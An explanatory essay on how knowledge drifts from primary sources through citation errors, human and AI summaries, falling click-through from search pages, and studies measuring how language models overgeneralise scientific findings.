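# How knowledge drifts from its sources when AI summaries replace reading

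## Sources, summaries and citation errors before language models

Most people learn what a research paper, a court judgment or a law contains without reading it. They rely on a news story, a textbook, a review article or, increasingly, a few paragraphs written by a language model, an AI system trained to predict text. These accounts are shorter than the primary source, the document in which someone first set out the finding, event or argument, so they omit details and change the wording. Knowledge drifts when the new wording spreads and nobody compares it with the original. This drift predates AI summaries, and researchers have measured it in scientific papers since the 1980s. Their figures are the human baseline for judging language models.

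### The path of a claim

Suppose a hospital tests a drug called relvanol on 400 patients over 70 who are recovering from hip surgery. Half take relvanol and half take a placebo. Over twelve weeks, 60 of the 200 placebo patients fall, compared with 42 of the 200 on the drug. The trial report, which is the primary source, gives these numbers and notes that the doctors excluded anyone with kidney disease. Its abstract summarizes the result as a 30% reduction in falls among older patients after hip surgery. A year later, a literature review, an article surveying the published work on a question, covers forty trials and gives this one a single sentence, "Relvanol reduces falls in older people." A family doctor then asks a chatbot about falls, and it answers that relvanol prevents them, with a link to the review. She prescribes it to a 68-year-old man with weak kidneys who lives at home, though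 his age and his kidneys would have excluded him from the trial.

The chatbot in this story used retrieval: software fetched documents from the web and gave them to the model before it answered. A deep research agent goes further by searching, reading and writing a cited report over many steps without supervision. A summary chain is a path in which each text derives from the previous summary and not from the trial. The doctor's link gave her one step of the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and what happened to it on the way. If the chatbot's answer ends up on a web page, it may also become training data. Repeated training on such output can make later models less accurate and less varied, which researchers call model collapse. Knowledge collapse is the corresponding worry that people's collective knowledge will shrink or narrow because AI answers replace their own inquiry.

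### Four failures

A summary or citation can leave out details that limit a finding. "Relvanol reduced falls by 30%" is true of the trial, but without the details about surgery, age and kidneys, the reader will think of her own patients. The best-known real case is a short letter from 1980 about opioid use among hospital patients. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens recount in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation* (2025) that it had over 600 citations by 2017, and that fewer than 20% of the citing publications mentioned the hospital setting. Those citations helped build the belief that opioid prescriptions carried little risk of addiction.

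A citation can also change a claim, for example by stating that "Relvanol prevents fractures" when the trial did not measure fractures. *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield, 2025) asked researchers to judge real citations of their own articles, and one complained that the citing authors had turned a strong correlation into causation. Overgeneralisation, which means stating a finding more broadly than the source does, could be classed as either a change or an omission. Shortening "reduced falls in patients over 70 after hip surgery" to "reduces falls in older people" only removes detail and the past tense, but it produces a different claim. Anyone who counts errors has to decide how to classify such cases.

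An invented reference cites a work that does not exist. The literature on AI mostly calls this a hallucinated or fabricated citation, but people have also produced them without AI. MetaFilter's *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2020) quotes the management scholar Anne-Wil Harzing on an article that someone had made up to illustrate the publisher Elsevier's reference format. Nearly 400 articles in the Web of Science database cited the made-up article.

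An unsupported citation, by contrast, leads to a real work that does not support the sentence citing it. For example, a sentence about relvanol and falls might cite a study of relvanol and sleep in which nobody counted falls. One researcher who answered Wakeling and colleagues thought a citing author had picked the article only because its title contained the word "transporter".

Some of these failures are harder to catch than others. A catalogue search will usually expose an invented reference within minutes, but someone has to read the cited work to catch an unsupported citation or an altered claim. Omission is probably the hardest to catch, since every word of the summary may be correct and the checker must know which missing detail would have mattered. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* (Mogull, 2017) opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of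 the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary".

### When it is rational to rely on other people's reading

The doctor could have read the relvanol trial, but not every trial behind every prescription she writes. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that it would be irrational to try. In his argument, person A has investigated a proposition *p* and has evidence for it. Person B has no such evidence, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig held that it is then rational for B to believe *p*, even if B could not understand A's evidence if shown it.

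B's reasons are unusual because they are not evidence for *p*. The case for *p* gets no stronger when B learns that A has made it. Hardwig defended this view against the objection that an expert's opinion is itself some evidence. If another expert, C, has evidence against *p*, he replied, then A's evidence counts against C's, and B's trust in A adds nothing further. He did not think it mattered much whether B's reasons are called "evidence", since they depend on A's either way.

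Hardwig thought that people who tried to think everything through for themselves, without relying on experts, would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. Consulting a second expert about the first only adds another person to trust. Scientists also depend on other experts. Hardwig described a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it, and he regarded most footnotes that cite references as appeals to authority.

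To be sound, such a chain "must end with someone who possesses the necessary evidence", because deferring to others cannot establish that something is true. Hardwig put less emphasis on a further requirement, that others be able to check, but his argument depends on it. A layperson has little chance of spotting a biased or dishonest expert. Other experts have a better chance because they can test the arguments themselves. For the doctor, this means that somebody between her and the trial must have read the trial report, and that other people must be able to open it and compare. If the reviewer took the sentence from an older review whose author had seen only a press release, her trust is as reasonable as before, but the chain doesn't lead to anyone who read the trial report. A language model can also be part of this chain. Whether she has good reasons to trust it there depends on how often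 it passes claims on intact, which has to be measured.

### Misprints as evidence of copying

In 2026, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before peer review, revived the question of how many authors have read what they cite when it announced that it would ban people for invented references. Some academics responded that good scholars read everything they cite, and others found the idea ridiculous. According to 4gravitons' *Should You Read What You Cite?* (2026), it depends on the field and on what the citation is for. Reading the source presumably matters more when a citation supports a medical claim than when it gives a colleague credit.

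In *Read before you cite!*, Simkin and Roychowdhury (2003) used misprints in citations to estimate how many authors read the papers they cite. They examined about 4,300 citations of a famous 1973 physics paper. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times. Authors working independently would not make the same slip 78 times, so most of them must have copied the reference from somebody else's list.

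The estimate comes from the ratio of these numbers, and Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, set out the reasoning in full. Of the 196 faulty citations, 45 introduced an error and 151 repeated one, so each error spread to about 3.4 further papers. People who copy a reference do not know whether it is faulty, so correct references ought to spread at the same rate. For each citation made from the original there should then be about 3.4 copies. With *D* for the distinct misprints and *T* for all misprints, the share *R* of citations made from the original is

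*R* ≈ *D*/*T* = 45/196 ≈ 0.23.

A fuller model allows for fresh mistakes by copiers. Each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper, consults the original with probability *R* or copies with probability 1 − *R*, and in either case makes a new misprint with some small probability. For *N* citations in total this gives

*R* = (*D*/*T*) × (*N* − *T*)/(*N* − *D*) ≈ 0.22,

and a correction for the limited number of citations lowers it to 0.17. Hence the much-repeated conclusion that only about 20% of citing authors had read the paper.

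The main objection is that copying a reference does not prove that the author never read the work. A physicist may know an article well and still copy its page numbers from a colleague's bibliography. In 2003 Simkin and Roychowdhury answered that this must be rare. They argued that before the internet, copying a reference took about as much effort as typing it from the original, and that anyone who had used a faulty reference to find the paper would probably have noticed the fault. By 2011 they granted that they could not rigorously prove this and appealed to Occam's razor, which is not a strong reply. They also define "reader" very broadly, to include anyone who consulted the paper or a trusted database when compiling the reference list. The misprints measure how references were copied, and any conclusion about whether the papers were read is a guess.

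The result holds up better as a measure of copying. Critics pointed out that some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors could make the same one by chance. The 2003 paper put the odds of a match at one in 10,000, which is far too low because a four-digit page number has only 36 variants with a single wrong digit. But even at one in fifty, the figure in the 2011 reply, chance would produce only about four instances of the most common error, which appeared 78 times. Counting repeats by overlapping groups of authors only once raises the estimated share of citing authors who read the paper from 23% to 29%. Across twelve well-known papers, that estimate ranged from 11% to 58%. *Who reads and who cites?*, which fits a different model to Web of Science data, puts the share of copied references at about 85%. A physicist who had studied citation statistics thought 50% was a more likely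 figure for reading, according to the US Office of Research Integrity's *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003).

For *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked 9,380 authors about 17,154 references in their own papers. The respondents said that 54% of the references had little or no influence on their work, but they reported knowing highly cited papers better than obscure ones. Simkin and Roychowdhury could study only famous papers, because no others collect enough misprints. If the survey answers are honest, the people citing those famous papers should be more likely than usual to have read them. Either copied misprints overstate how often people cite papers without reading them, or reading is even rarer in the rest of the literature.

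Copying can spread errors in quotations as well as in page numbers. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an older study in which Hoerman and Nowicke examined a passage from the philosopher Ortega that two sociologists had misquoted in three places. Seven later papers cited the sociologists and quoted the passage, and six of them repeated all three errors.

### How citation alone made a claim authoritative

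*How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009), by the neurologist Steven Greenberg, gives the fullest account of what distorted citation does to a scientific belief. β amyloid is a protein that accumulates in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Many specialists also believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce the protein and are damaged by it. Greenberg collected every English-language paper in the medical database PubMed that addressed this belief up to October 2007, and found 242 papers linked by 675 citations.

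He compared four laboratory papers that supported the belief, all from one laboratory, with six whose data weakened or refuted it. The four received 94% of the 214 citations to this evidence, and the six received 6%. Two of the six came from the same laboratory as the four, so the bias seems to have been against the results rather than the people. Authors left the six out even though nobody had published a rebuttal of them.

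Much of the claim's spread came through review articles. Greenberg traced the citation paths that lead from paper to paper through their references and found that 95% of them ran through four reviews by a single research group. He used the term "amplification" for the growth in citations supporting a claim when the papers they lead to contain no data on it. Supportive citations grew sevenfold between 1996 and 2007.

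Later papers also changed the wording of the findings they cited. One laboratory had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a "few fibres" containing it in the other two. Three later papers cited this as confirmation. Another group had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited the group when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Of 37 citations supporting this claim about timing, nine were to papers that did not address timing.

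To test the effect of selective citing, Greenberg simulated a literature in which every supportive statement also acknowledged the contrary data available at the time. Five of the six neglected papers then ranked as authorities under the kind of calculation that search engines use to rank web pages. He did no experiments on the disease and did not show that the belief was false. He also studied only one claim, which is not enough to establish how common the pattern is. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes the same pattern in research on lung surgery for bowel cancer that has spread. An article questioning the operation received only two citations in a network of 72 papers.

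Greenberg's case is a problem for anyone reassured by Hardwig. The chain did end with people who had evidence, and some of the citing authors had presumably read it, but a doctor who trusted the reviews would still have thought the matter far more settled than it was.

### How often human citations are wrong

Estimating how often citations are wrong requires comparing a broad sample of them with their sources. Researchers who do this separate citation errors, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, from quotation errors, where the source does not support the claim quoted or paraphrased from it. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 such studies with 32,074 quotations and found that 16.9% were incorrect (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

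Major errors, in which the citing authors seriously misrepresent the source or make a claim it does not support, made up 8.0% of quotations. In one example, a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome cited sources that did not mention the condition. Minor errors, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients, made up 7.8%. Many studies also count secondary quotations, in which authors cite a review for another paper's finding, and these made up 5.3%. The rates come from different sets of studies, so they do not add up to the total.

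Error rates vary widely around the pooled figure, and a new study of the same kind could plausibly find anything from 5% to 46%. Some of this variation comes from how quotations were counted. Authors often cite one reference several times, so Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations for the 22 studies that reported only the number of references. Those studies averaged 12.7% and the others 21.5%. The same adjustment explains why the pooled error rate seems to have fallen since 2015. Jergas and Baethge's *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* reported 25.4% that year, but the new method gives 17.0% for the same 28 studies. They found no trend in error rates across quotations published from 1984 to 2022.

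Error rates are similar outside medicine. Chen and colleagues cite a check of 3,347 claims in leading psychology journals, which found that about 19% left out crucial nuances or misrepresented the earlier research. In the survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 2,648 authors from all disciplines each judged one citation of their own work, and 16.6% did not consider it appropriate, with no significant difference between fields. When the question was put differently, 6.5% said their article was unrelated to the statement citing it and 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. Together these make 8.1%, almost exactly the medical rate for major errors. The close match may be partly luck, since only about 2% of the authors invited took part and people are not neutral judges of how others treat their work. Still, two very different methods suggest that roughly one citation in six has some error and one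 in twelve has a serious one.

These rates don't count every lost detail. In the same survey, 24.2% of authors thought the citation oversimplified their article, yet 43.7% of that group still found it appropriate. Scholars tolerate a good deal of omission from one another, so a test that penalizes a language model for each missing detail applies a stricter standard than the one behind the 16.9% figure. The studies also start from real sources, so they don't measure how often people invent references.

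Corrections are rare. In the survey, 46.4% of authors had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and done nothing about it, and only 11.3% had ever taken action. One explained that "life's too short to get that worried about it".

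## Whether people still open the source when they have a summary

The family doctor who asked about relvanol had a link to the review, and the review's reference list would have led her to the trial. Much of the worry about AI summaries assumes that people in her position no longer open the links. That assumption treats three separate claims as one: that people visit fewer pages, read fewer documents in full, and check fewer of the sources cited to them. Most of the data are counts of visits, which can include people who only glanced at the page.

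### Clicks from Google and ChatGPT

In May 2024 Google began showing US users AI Overviews by default. These are machine-written summaries that usually sit above the search results. The best evidence on how they affect clicks is a randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. In January 2026 they recruited 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 people, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The extension redirected the remaining 295 to Google's conversational AI Mode, but so many of them quit or bypassed it that Agarwal and Sen treat this part as exploratory.

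About 42% of searches triggered an Overview, whether or not it was shown. In those searches, people who saw the Overview clicked through to outside websites 0.38 times per search, 38% less than the 0.61 among people who did not see it. With the Overview, 72% of searches led to no outside click, compared with 54% without it. When a search triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests that the extension changed nothing else that mattered. The difference came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. Both groups searched equally often, so people who saw Overviews did not make up for the lost clicks with extra searches.

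An earlier study has a more representative sample but a weaker design. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) uses data from 900 US adults who agreed to have their browsing tracked throughout March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 searches produced an AI summary. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

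Searches with and without a summary also differed in other ways. Google summarized 60% of searches that began with a question word but only 8% of one- or two-word searches. Someone who types the name of a shop probably wants its website, while someone who types a question may be content with an answer. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) therefore reanalysed the Pew data, allowing for the length and form of each search and for each person's habits. For a short search that was not a question, the odds of a click were still roughly half as high when a summary appeared. They don't claim that summaries caused the difference, but the later experiment supports that conclusion.

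People leave ChatGPT for other websites even less often. In *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026) examined US desktop browsing records from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions included a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. Some of this gap is expected, because people also use ChatGPT for tasks that have no source to open, such as writing a cover letter. Shi and colleagues could not see what people typed, but the gap hardly changed when they compared sessions from the same household with similar browsing around them. The gap matters more as ChatGPT grows, and in November 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's search volume at one-fifth of Google's.

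### Wikipedia's missing readers

Wikipedia is the best-documented case of a source losing visits, because its traffic figures are public. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs it, reported that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% from the same months a year earlier. Villa (2026), in *Wikipedia's traffic drop*, found a larger fall over a longer period. Views of 5,000 sampled articles on core topics in eight languages were 26% lower in the year to March 2026 than in 2016–2019.

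Only some of this is due to AI Overviews. Google launched them in the United States months before the European Union, and *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) uses this gap to estimate their effect. It compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German, and separately in French, from December 2023 to December 2024. After the US launch, English articles lost 5.45% of their search visits relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, or about 100 million visits a month. The drop must have been larger for searches that showed an Overview, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and Google showed Overviews for only some searches. Google disputes the study's measure of search visits, according to *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews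 And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026).

In their averages, search visits per English article were about 16% lower after Overviews launched than before, but visits to German and French articles, which had no launch, also fell by about 11%. So about two-thirds of the English fall seems to have had some cause other than Overviews. That cause may be partly seasonal, since the earlier period ran from December to April.

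Villa suspects that language models are the largest cause of the long decline, but he also names social media, apps and changes at Google. English Wikipedia lost the least, about 15%, although English speakers use chatbots heavily. Views of articles on mathematics, physical sciences and technology fell by 43% to 85%, while biography and geography lost less than 10% in half of the languages. This pattern fits a shift to chatbots, which are convenient for mathematics questions, but Villa says he does not know the reason for it.

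An article in Wikipedia's community newspaper, The Signpost (2026), puts more weight on a generational change than on AI. Its author argues that younger people scroll through fragments instead of searching and reading, and calls AI "an accelerant, not the fire". Paywalls can't explain a decline at Wikipedia, which is free, though they may explain why readers give up on a newspaper or a journal. Bots produced more than 88 billion page views in 2025, so the count of human views also depends on how well the Wikimedia Foundation recognizes bots.

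The Wikimedia Foundation says in its draft plan for 2026–27 that nearly 90% of visitors have historically come through Google and that this traffic is now in "structural decline". One of its targets is to keep the fall in page views from Google below 10% by the end of December (Datta, 2026, *Demystifying the 2026–27 Annual Plan*).

### Reading and checking

A lost visit does not always mean lost reading. According to the foundation's plan, many people "visit briefly, find a single fact, and leave", and an Overview that supplies the fact replaces very little reading. Reading would also fall less than visits if the people who still click through read more, and Google has claimed that Overviews send websites better traffic. Agarwal and Sen tested this in a later article on their experiment, which puts the loss of clicks at 39.8%. People who clicked through stayed equally long, and left at once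 equally often, whether or not they had seen Overviews. With about 40% fewer visits of the same length, time spent on outside pages after those searches should also fall by about 40%, which makes a decline in reading likely. But time on a page is a poor guide to whether anyone read it to the end, and none of these studies measured that.

People rarely check a summary against its sources. Pew's panel clicked a cited source on only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Pew counted only the first three cited links, as many as a desktop page showed without a further click, so the true figure may be a little higher. Agarwal and Sen found that links inside Overviews drew about 8% of all clicks. Some people may have checked an answer by opening an ordinary search result instead, but even if every click in Pew's data was a check, people checked on fewer than one visit in ten.

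The 1% figure doesn't show whether people check less than they used to, because a page of ten links contained no claim to verify and so there is no earlier rate to compare it with. The misprint studies suggest that, decades before language models, scholars commonly copied references without consulting the original.

### How researchers use AI to read

Cursor's *Elsevier reports* describes an Elsevier survey of about 3,200 researchers worldwide, in which 58% used AI, up from 34% a year earlier. The most common use was finding recent research, at 61%, and 51% used AI to collect and summarize literature. These two percentages presumably refer to AI users rather than all respondents, since 61% is more than the 58% who used AI at all. The survey figures don't show whether researchers used summaries to choose which papers to read or to avoid reading them.

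*Introducing ORKG ASK* (2025) reports usage logs from an AI tool for searching scholarly literature. Between May 2024 and February 2025, users asked 67,949 questions, clicked 19,723 links to other sites and made 7,595 downloads, or about 29 outside clicks for every 100 questions. In the data from Shi and colleagues, people whose surrounding browsing was mostly academic left ChatGPT for another website in 12.9% of sessions, more than twice the overall rate. People doing research seem to open sources more readily than the general public, though most questions on ORKG ASK still led to no click to another site.

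Neither log shows whether the person opened the particular paper that supported a claim. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) describes a dataset that lists, for each AI-written report, the papers cited and the paper links that users clicked. Researchers can use it to calculate how often readers followed a citation, but a click doesn't show whether the reader checked the claim against the paper.

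### What people learn from an answer

People who read a summary instead of opening the sources may learn less. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) ran seven online and laboratory experiments with 10,462 participants, comparing people who learned about a topic from a language model's synthesis with people who learned from ordinary web links. Those who used the language model reported shallower knowledge. Melumad and Yun argue that this happens even when the core facts are the same, because people who get links have to find, compare and combine the material themselves.

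Some participants also wrote advice based on what they had learned, and 1,501 evaluators judged it without knowing how the writer had done the research. *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025), from the library news site infoDOCKET, reports that the evaluators found advice written after using a language model less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, and were less willing to follow it. This is stronger evidence than the self-reports because the evaluators were not rating their own knowledge.

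With samples this large, even a small difference can be statistically reliable, so the direction of the result is more certain than its practical importance. Ratings of advice are also an indirect measure of knowledge. PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* notes that participants were paid regardless of the quality of their advice. A doctor deciding on a prescription has more reason to look further, but less time.

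A fluent answer may also leave people thinking they know more than they do. In *Doom Researching*, Adhikari (2026) argues that readers can mistake the clarity of an AI answer for their own understanding. The paper has no data of its own, but it draws on experiments by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, who found that searching the internet made people overrate the knowledge in their own heads. Melumad and Yun found that people who used a language model thought they knew less than people who had searched the web. But because web searching inflated confidence in the older experiments, both groups could have been overconfident, the web searchers more so. To find out, researchers would have to compare how much people think they know with how well they do on a test.

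### Readers who would not have come anyway

The strongest point in favour of summaries is that most searches never led to a source anyway. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, 54 of every 100 searches ended without an outside click even when the extension hid the Overview. Showing it raised the number to 72. So the Overview replaced a visit in roughly 18 searches and gave a written answer in roughly 54 where the person would have opened nothing. If that answer was accurate, those people may well have learned something, but they did not seem to value it much. In the final survey, people who had gone two weeks without Overviews were just as satisfied with their searches and found information just as easily.

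Summaries may also lead people to sources. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) studied people's everyday browsing in *Beyond Search* and found that using language models was associated with individuals exploring more of the web. The household data from Shi and colleagues suggest that this may not last. After a household started using ChatGPT regularly, its searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks, then fell to about 39% below their earlier level after about five months. People choose when to start using ChatGPT, so it may not have caused either change.

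Compared with Google, ChatGPT sends a larger share of its outside visits to reference sites (13.1 percentage points more) and academic sites (5.4 points more), and a smaller share to social media (15.7 points less). The few users who go on to other sites may also look at several pages. Shi and colleagues counted about 168,000 outside visits and 409,000 ChatGPT sessions, which comes to seven or eight visits for each session that produced any, if all of the visits belong to recorded sessions. Some people evidently use the answer to find things to read, but about three-quarters of the households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to another website in ten months.

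## What changes when a model summarises a single paper

People who do not open the source know a finding only from the summary's wording, which can make the finding much broader even when every number is correct.

### One abstract, changed line by line

Suppose the abstract of the relvanol trial ends, "Over twelve weeks, relvanol reduced falls by 30% compared with placebo in patients over 70 recovering from hip surgery. It may help to prevent falls in this group." A model that shortens this passage could make four changes, shown here cumulatively.

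| Change | Sentence after the change |
|---|---|
| Drop the sample, the duration and the number | Relvanol reduced falls in older patients. |
| Turn the past tense into the present | Relvanol reduces falls in older patients. |
| Remove the hedge "may help to" | Relvanol prevents falls in older patients. |
| Turn the result into advice | Doctors should consider relvanol for older patients at risk of falling. |

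Leaving out that the patients had just had hip surgery matters because they may fall for different reasons from other people their age. Changing "reduced" to "reduces" turns a result in 400 patients into a claim about what the drug does in general. The hedge is needed because, with 42 falls against 60, the 95% confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 1% to one of about 50%. A result about falls also doesn't settle whether doctors should prescribe the drug, which depends on side effects, cost and alternatives. The trial excluded people with kidney disease, but the abstract didn't mention this, so a model given only the abstract could not have kept that detail.

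A summary can also present a correlation as a cause. The press office of the journal *Science* spent a year testing whether ChatGPT Plus could write its research summaries. When one paper reported a correlation between higher childhood body mass index and schizophrenia, ChatGPT offered the headline "Childhood obesity increases schizophrenia risk, new study finds", according to The Last Word on Nothing's *Why Science’s press team won’t be using AI to write releases* (2025). Abigail Eisenstadt, who led the test, said that to catch the mistake she would have had to read the whole study, including the methods.

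### How Peters and Chin-Yee measured overgeneralisation

The main study of these changes is Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, four chosen in early 2024 and six newer ones tested in March 2025. The models summarized 200 abstracts, half from leading medical journals and half from multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*. Some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

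Two researchers then checked each text's claims about results for three features. The first is a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no "some", "many" or "75%", such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events". The second is any result stated in the present tense, and the third is any recommendation to act. They classed a text as "generalized" if it had at least one of these features and "restricted" if it had none. A third researcher recoded 100 of the texts without knowing which came from models, and largely agreed. The researchers checked only whether a summary went further than its source, not whether its broader claims were true or justified.

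One flagged summary concerned the diabetes drug dulaglutide. The original conclusion was that, in young people with type 2 diabetes, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks but had no effect on body mass index. Peters and Chin-Yee quote the summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B, which called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The summary omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the lack of effect on body mass index, and added the claim that the drug was safe.

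The next table gives the share of models' summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that contained a generalized claim. Such claims appeared in 20% of the abstracts themselves.

| Model | Plain request | "Step by step" | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
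| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 2 | 19% | not tested | not tested |

The study's best-known figure, that the worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases, comes from subtracting the abstracts' 20% from these rates. The 26% is for DeepSeek with a plain request, and the 73% is for LLaMA 3.3 with a request for accuracy. Utrecht University's announcement, *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, changed this to "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. That is a stronger claim than the study's, since a broader conclusion may still be accurate.

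A net score can also hide errors that cancel out. Across all 200 abstracts, Claude 2 had a net overgeneralisation of zero, but it broadened 10 restricted abstracts and narrowed 13 generalised ones. Most of ChatGPT-4o's errors were in one direction. Given a plain request, it broadened 48 of the 100 medical abstracts and narrowed 3.

Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models generalized significantly more than the abstracts, and that GPT-3.5 Turbo and the three Claude models did not. But ChatGPT-4.5, in the first group, had nearly the same rate (41%) as Claude 3.7 Sonnet (40%), in the second, and both rates were about twice that of the abstracts. Newer models, including Claude, generally did worse than older ones from the same company, although ChatGPT-4.5 did better than ChatGPT-4o.

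For the human comparison, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the 100 full articles, which already had summaries by medical experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they generalized. The odds of a generalized claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the human ones (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). An odds ratio overstates how much more likely a common event is, though people often repeat this one as "five times as likely". If 40% of human summaries contained a broad claim, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at about 76%, which is less than twice as likely. The 4.85 is also an average across models whose odds ratios ranged from about 2 for GPT-4 Turbo to 17 for ChatGPT-4o and 29 for DeepSeek.

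Telling models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a generalized claim (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy made it more likely, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one. Summary length may be another explanation. A text counted as "generalized" if it contained at least one broad claim, so longer summaries had more chances to qualify, and the analysis did not adjust for length. If the request produced longer summaries, the rate could have risen even if the models wrote each sentence as carefully as before.

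### Is a broader sentence an error?

*Journal Watch* is a demanding standard. Peters and Chin-Yee concede that press offices and marketing departments may exaggerate more than *Journal Watch*'s writers do, and Utrecht's announcement gives that some support. A later study, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), compared human summaries with those of five models on five collections of documents, one of them made up of science news. When the researchers checked claims only against the source, the human-written science news scored below the models' average, apparently because the writers had added background. Its scores recovered when the researchers accepted outside knowledge as support. So models might compare better with journalists than with the experts at *Journal Watch*. But the main finding does not depend on *Journal Watch*, because the models also claimed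 more than the abstracts and articles they were summarising.

Grawitch raises a more basic objection in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*. He argues that abstracts are among the most restrained parts of a paper, that discussion sections routinely generalize much further, and that readers expect a summary to do some interpreting. On this view, the study mistook a difference in genre for bias. The study's own figures give him some support, since 88 of the 100 abstracts from multidisciplinary journals already contained a generalized claim, which makes generalizing the norm for scientists writing outside medicine.

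His point about discussion sections has less support. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a language model rate how strongly each section of some 14,000 articles stated the main result. In six of eight journals, the discussion stated it less strongly than any other section, including the abstract. In the other two, which covered the humanities and social sciences, the sections were about equal. Thelwall measured how strong the claims were, not how broad, and all the journals came from one publisher. Still, the abstract does not look like an unusually cautious standard, and a model that can read only the abstract because the article is behind a paywall may start from an overconfident version of the finding.

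The broader wording may mislead some readers about how widely a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026), 432 people rated 18 research conclusions, each in a generic, past-tense or hedged version. They thought past-tense conclusions applied less broadly than generic ones by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, a real but not large difference. Psychologists and biomedical researchers reacted more strongly to the tense than laypeople did, and an earlier study of laypeople found no such effect.

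This suggests that the types of change deserve different weights. A switch from "was" to "is" probably does a lay reader little harm, and restoring the past tense would give little protection. Losing "after hip surgery" is more serious, because no reader can recover it from the sentence. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which summaries of medical evidence overgeneralised by leaving out similar details, such as the subtype of a disease. Peters and Chin-Yee's headline rates combine all these changes and leave out others, such as the false cause in the schizophrenia headline.

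### Newer models

All ten models are now out of date. Grawitch had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the study itself, using its three prompts, and they did not reliably produce the same generalizations. He calls this result anecdotal, and he tested only one article.

Liu and colleagues tested models from 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Three crowd workers rated each summary without knowing who or what had written it. They ranked the human summary above a given model's in 66% to 90% of cases, and other language models also preferred the human summaries when they did the rating. On a five-point scale, human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for informativeness and faithfulness to the source, while GPT and Claude scored higher for coherence. Holistic ratings may therefore overstate the quality of model summaries, because fluent prose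 can make up for missing content. However, the gaps in faithfulness are modest, and crowd workers are not specialists. Some of the collections also consisted of novels, laws or groups of documents, so the study only partly tests how well models summarise a single paper.

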